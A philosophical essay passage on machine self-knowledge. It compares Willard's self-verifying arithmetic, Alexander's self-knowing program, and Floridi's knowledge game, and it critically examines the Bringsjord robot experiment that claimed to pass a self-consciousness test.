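A machine may hold a true belief about itself without any justification for it. Willard's sentence S states that the whole machine, including S as an axiom, is consistent. S is true in IS(PA) but would be false in PA. Willard says such machines have an "almost instinctive form of faith" in their consistency, and accepts that this is less than a full proof.

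A designer who added S without knowing Willard's consistency argument might be lucky, but the machine's reasoning would be exactly the same.

A machine has no argument for any of its axioms, and Q has none for x + 0 = x, but S needs support that x + 0 = x does not. x + 0 = x is true whichever machine lists it, while the truth of S depends on the machine's other axioms, so the same words can be true for one machine and false for another.

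Some self-beliefs are supported by a check that could have failed. Q proves "I prove 0 = 0" by checking a particular proof line by line, and it would have rejected that proof if a line had broken the rules. PA's belief that it has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most 20 symbols can rest on a search that would have found any such proof. By contrast, nothing inside Willard's machine could have led it to reject S.

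### Beliefs that change with the program

If a machine knows itself and we change its program so that one of its self-beliefs would become false, the new program should have a correct belief in its place. A label that reads "3 kg" may be correct, but unlike a scale's reading, it doesn't change when someone takes something out of the box. This requirement is only a proposal, and neither Willard nor Alexander states it. It resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that someone who knows p would not believe p if it were false.

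No machine with classical logic can meet this requirement for the belief "I am consistent". If a change makes the machine inconsistent, the machine can prove everything, including its own consistency, so it keeps the belief when it should lose it. For example, adding the axiom that multiplication is total makes IS(PA) inconsistent, but S remains on the list.

Alexander's machine that knows its own program is more interesting, because two programs for it behave differently. Recall that programs e and f(e) list the same sentences, namely the consequences of axioms that include K(p) ↔ ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_e. But the number e enters these axioms in different ways:

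- **Program f(e)** contains e as a fixed numeral.
- **Program e** computes it. It stores a smaller program m and runs m with m as the input. From this input, m works out the number of the whole program, which is e, and puts it into the axioms.

Suppose an engineer wants the machine to know a truth of arithmetic, A, that is not on the list. She adds A and K(A) to the axioms. If she edits program f(e), the axioms still contain K(A) ↔ ⌜A⌝ ∈ W_e, so the new program derives the false statement that program e lists A. If she makes the change inside m, the new program runs the edited m on itself, computes its own new number and puts that into the axioms. Its belief about its program is correct again, because Alexander's proof still applies when the added axiom is true.

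This works only for changes to m. If she leaves m alone and adds an instruction outside it to print A and K(A), m still computes the number e, and the resulting list contradicts the facts about program e. A program that read its complete code from memory before writing its axioms would handle both changes.

So two programs can have all the same beliefs even though only one of them would correct its belief about itself after an edit. This difference doesn't appear in the list of beliefs, and someone who wants evidence of self-knowledge has to examine the program or change it. In Alexander's language, "I am program number e" means only that program e lists the same sentences as the program that believes it. Program f(e) therefore believes it correctly without being program e.

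Q has a related limitation. It proves every true sentence of the form "program n lists p", so it has correct beliefs about what Q, PA and every other machine prove. But none of its theorems identifies one of these machines as itself. If we remove an axiom from Q, the formula Prov still describes the old machine with seven axioms.

### The knowledge game

Changing a program requires access to it, but behavioural tests try to detect self-knowledge from a machine's answers alone. Floridi's *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* proposes such a test in response to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who asked how you know you are not a zombie, a being that behaves like a human but has no conscious experience.

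Three prisoners have to work out what state they are in. A guard shows them five objects, gives each prisoner one of the three objects of the same kind, and puts the other two away.

| Objects | What gives the answer away | Who can win, according to Floridi |
|---|---|---|
| three red hats and two blue ones | the other prisoners' hats and answers | anyone who can reason, including a computer |
| three pairs of painful boots and two ordinary pairs | the pain | anyone with a suitable sensor |
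| three glasses of water and two of a drink that makes people deaf | hearing the question | humans and zombies, but not the artificial agents of the time |
| three harmless tablets and two that make people unable to speak | hearing one's own answer | only a self-conscious agent |

In the game with hats, the first two prisoners say they do not know the colour of their own hats, and the third can then work out his. The first prisoner's ignorance shows that the other two hats are not both blue. The third hat must therefore be red, because if it were blue, the second prisoner would have known that his own was red.

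With the tablets, the first prisoner has no such clues. He answers "Heaven knows", hears himself say it, and realises that he could not have spoken if he had taken the wrong tablet. Floridi argues that the prisoner must recognise that the agent who spoke and the agent whose state is in question are both himself. A zombie would hear the words without recognising them as its own.

Floridi admits that a group of zombies could still win. If they answer in turn, the last one hears three voices and knows that there are three players. It can then infer, without knowing which voice is its own, that all of them took harmless tablets. Floridi therefore counts only the first player's performance. He also dismisses preprogrammed answers as a "brittle trick".

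The part of the game a machine can carry out is not very demanding. The prisoner registers his own output and draws a conclusion from it. Q does something similar whenever it proves p and then proves "I prove p". Given the premise that defective machines prove nothing, Q could infer from this theorem that the machine Q is not defective. Q still lacks the step from "the machine Q" to "I", and Floridi assumes, without showing, that only consciousness can supply it.

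### Three robots and a silent pill

Selmer Bringsjord argued in 2010 that a robot could in principle win the game with tablets. Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information*, replied that the game was meant to let someone who is conscious show how they know it, not to challenge AI. He added that an agent passes a test only if it succeeds regularly and not just in a favourable setting. For example, someone who can read out only a text they have memorised does not know how to read.

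In 2015, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, reported two versions of the experiment. Both used a theorem prover for a logic with operators for knowledge, belief and speech. The robots started with a few premises:

- A robot that swallows a dumbing pill cannot speak afterwards.
- Robot R3 has swallowed either a dumbing pill or a placebo.
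- The moments of the experiment come in a certain order.
- Robots can draw conclusions from what they know by two simple rules of logic.

In the simulated version, a person gave R3 the placebo and typed a question asking whether R3 knew that it had not swallowed a dumbing pill. The prover found no proof, and R3 displayed "I don't know". The software then added the premise that R3 knows that he himself has just said "I don't know". The person typed the question again, and this time the prover found a proof.

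In the physical version, the experimenters tapped three small humanoid Nao robots on the head instead of giving them pills, and muted two of them. When someone asked which pill they had received, each robot failed to find a proof and tried to say "I don't know". Only the unmuted robot produced sound. It detected its own voice, updated its premises and said that it could now prove it had not received a dumbing pill.

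The robots derived a conclusion that they could not derive before, but the key premise was a formula added to the simulation, not something a robot perceived. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that a robot would have to hear an utterance and recognise it as its own, and that the formula stands in for this process. The formula contains a special symbol for "I myself", whereas the question is about R3. None of the listed premises states that "I myself" and R3 are the same agent. Identifying the two was the step that was supposed to show self-consciousness, and it presumably comes from how the designers set up the prover.

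The question concerns what R3 knows at the moment it says "I don't know", so the proof reaches the odd conclusion that R3 already knew the answer while denying that it did. This makes sense only if knowing includes everything that follows from one's premises, an idealisation that few people would meet.

REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, called the news reports of self-conscious robots a gross exaggeration. It argued that remembering what one has said may be necessary for self-consciousness but is not sufficient, and that even observing its own reasoning would not make a robot self-conscious. Bringsjord's paper also states that he does not believe any of these robots is self-conscious, and that the aim is to build machines that pass well-defined tests.

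The physical experiment is still better evidence than a sentence on a list, because the unmuted robot's belief was true and rested partly on something the robot heard, and the muted robots did not reach the same conclusion. A further control would be to mute a robot and play a recording of its own voice. If it then concluded that it had received the placebo, it would be responding to the sound and not to having spoken. One could also give R3 the dumbing pill in the simulation and see whether the software still adds the premise that R3 has spoken.

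### Four machines compared

The table applies the four requirements to one self-belief of each formal machine. It assumes that the axioms of PA are true. The last column concerns the kinds of edits described above.

| Machine and belief | Is it true? | Is it about the machine? | Does the machine have support for it? | Does it change correctly with the program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q: "I prove 0 = 0" | yes, and a finite run confirms it | yes, Prov describes Q's axioms and rules, but Q has no belief that it is Q | yes, it checks a proof | no, Prov still describes the old axioms |
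| Self-doubting machine: "I prove 0 = 1" | no, but no finite run refutes it | yes, in the same sense as for Q | no, it relies on a false axiom | no, removing that axiom removes the belief, although the machine did not prove 0 = 1 before or after |
| Willard's IS(PA): "I am consistent" | yes, but no finite run confirms it | yes, S describes all the axioms, including S | no, S is an axiom | no, S stays on the list when a new axiom makes the machine inconsistent |
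| Alexander's machine: "I am program number e" | yes, but no finite run confirms it | yes, though it identifies only what the program lists | no, it is an axiom, and only the designer has the proof | program f(e) does not change it; program e does if the edit is inside m |
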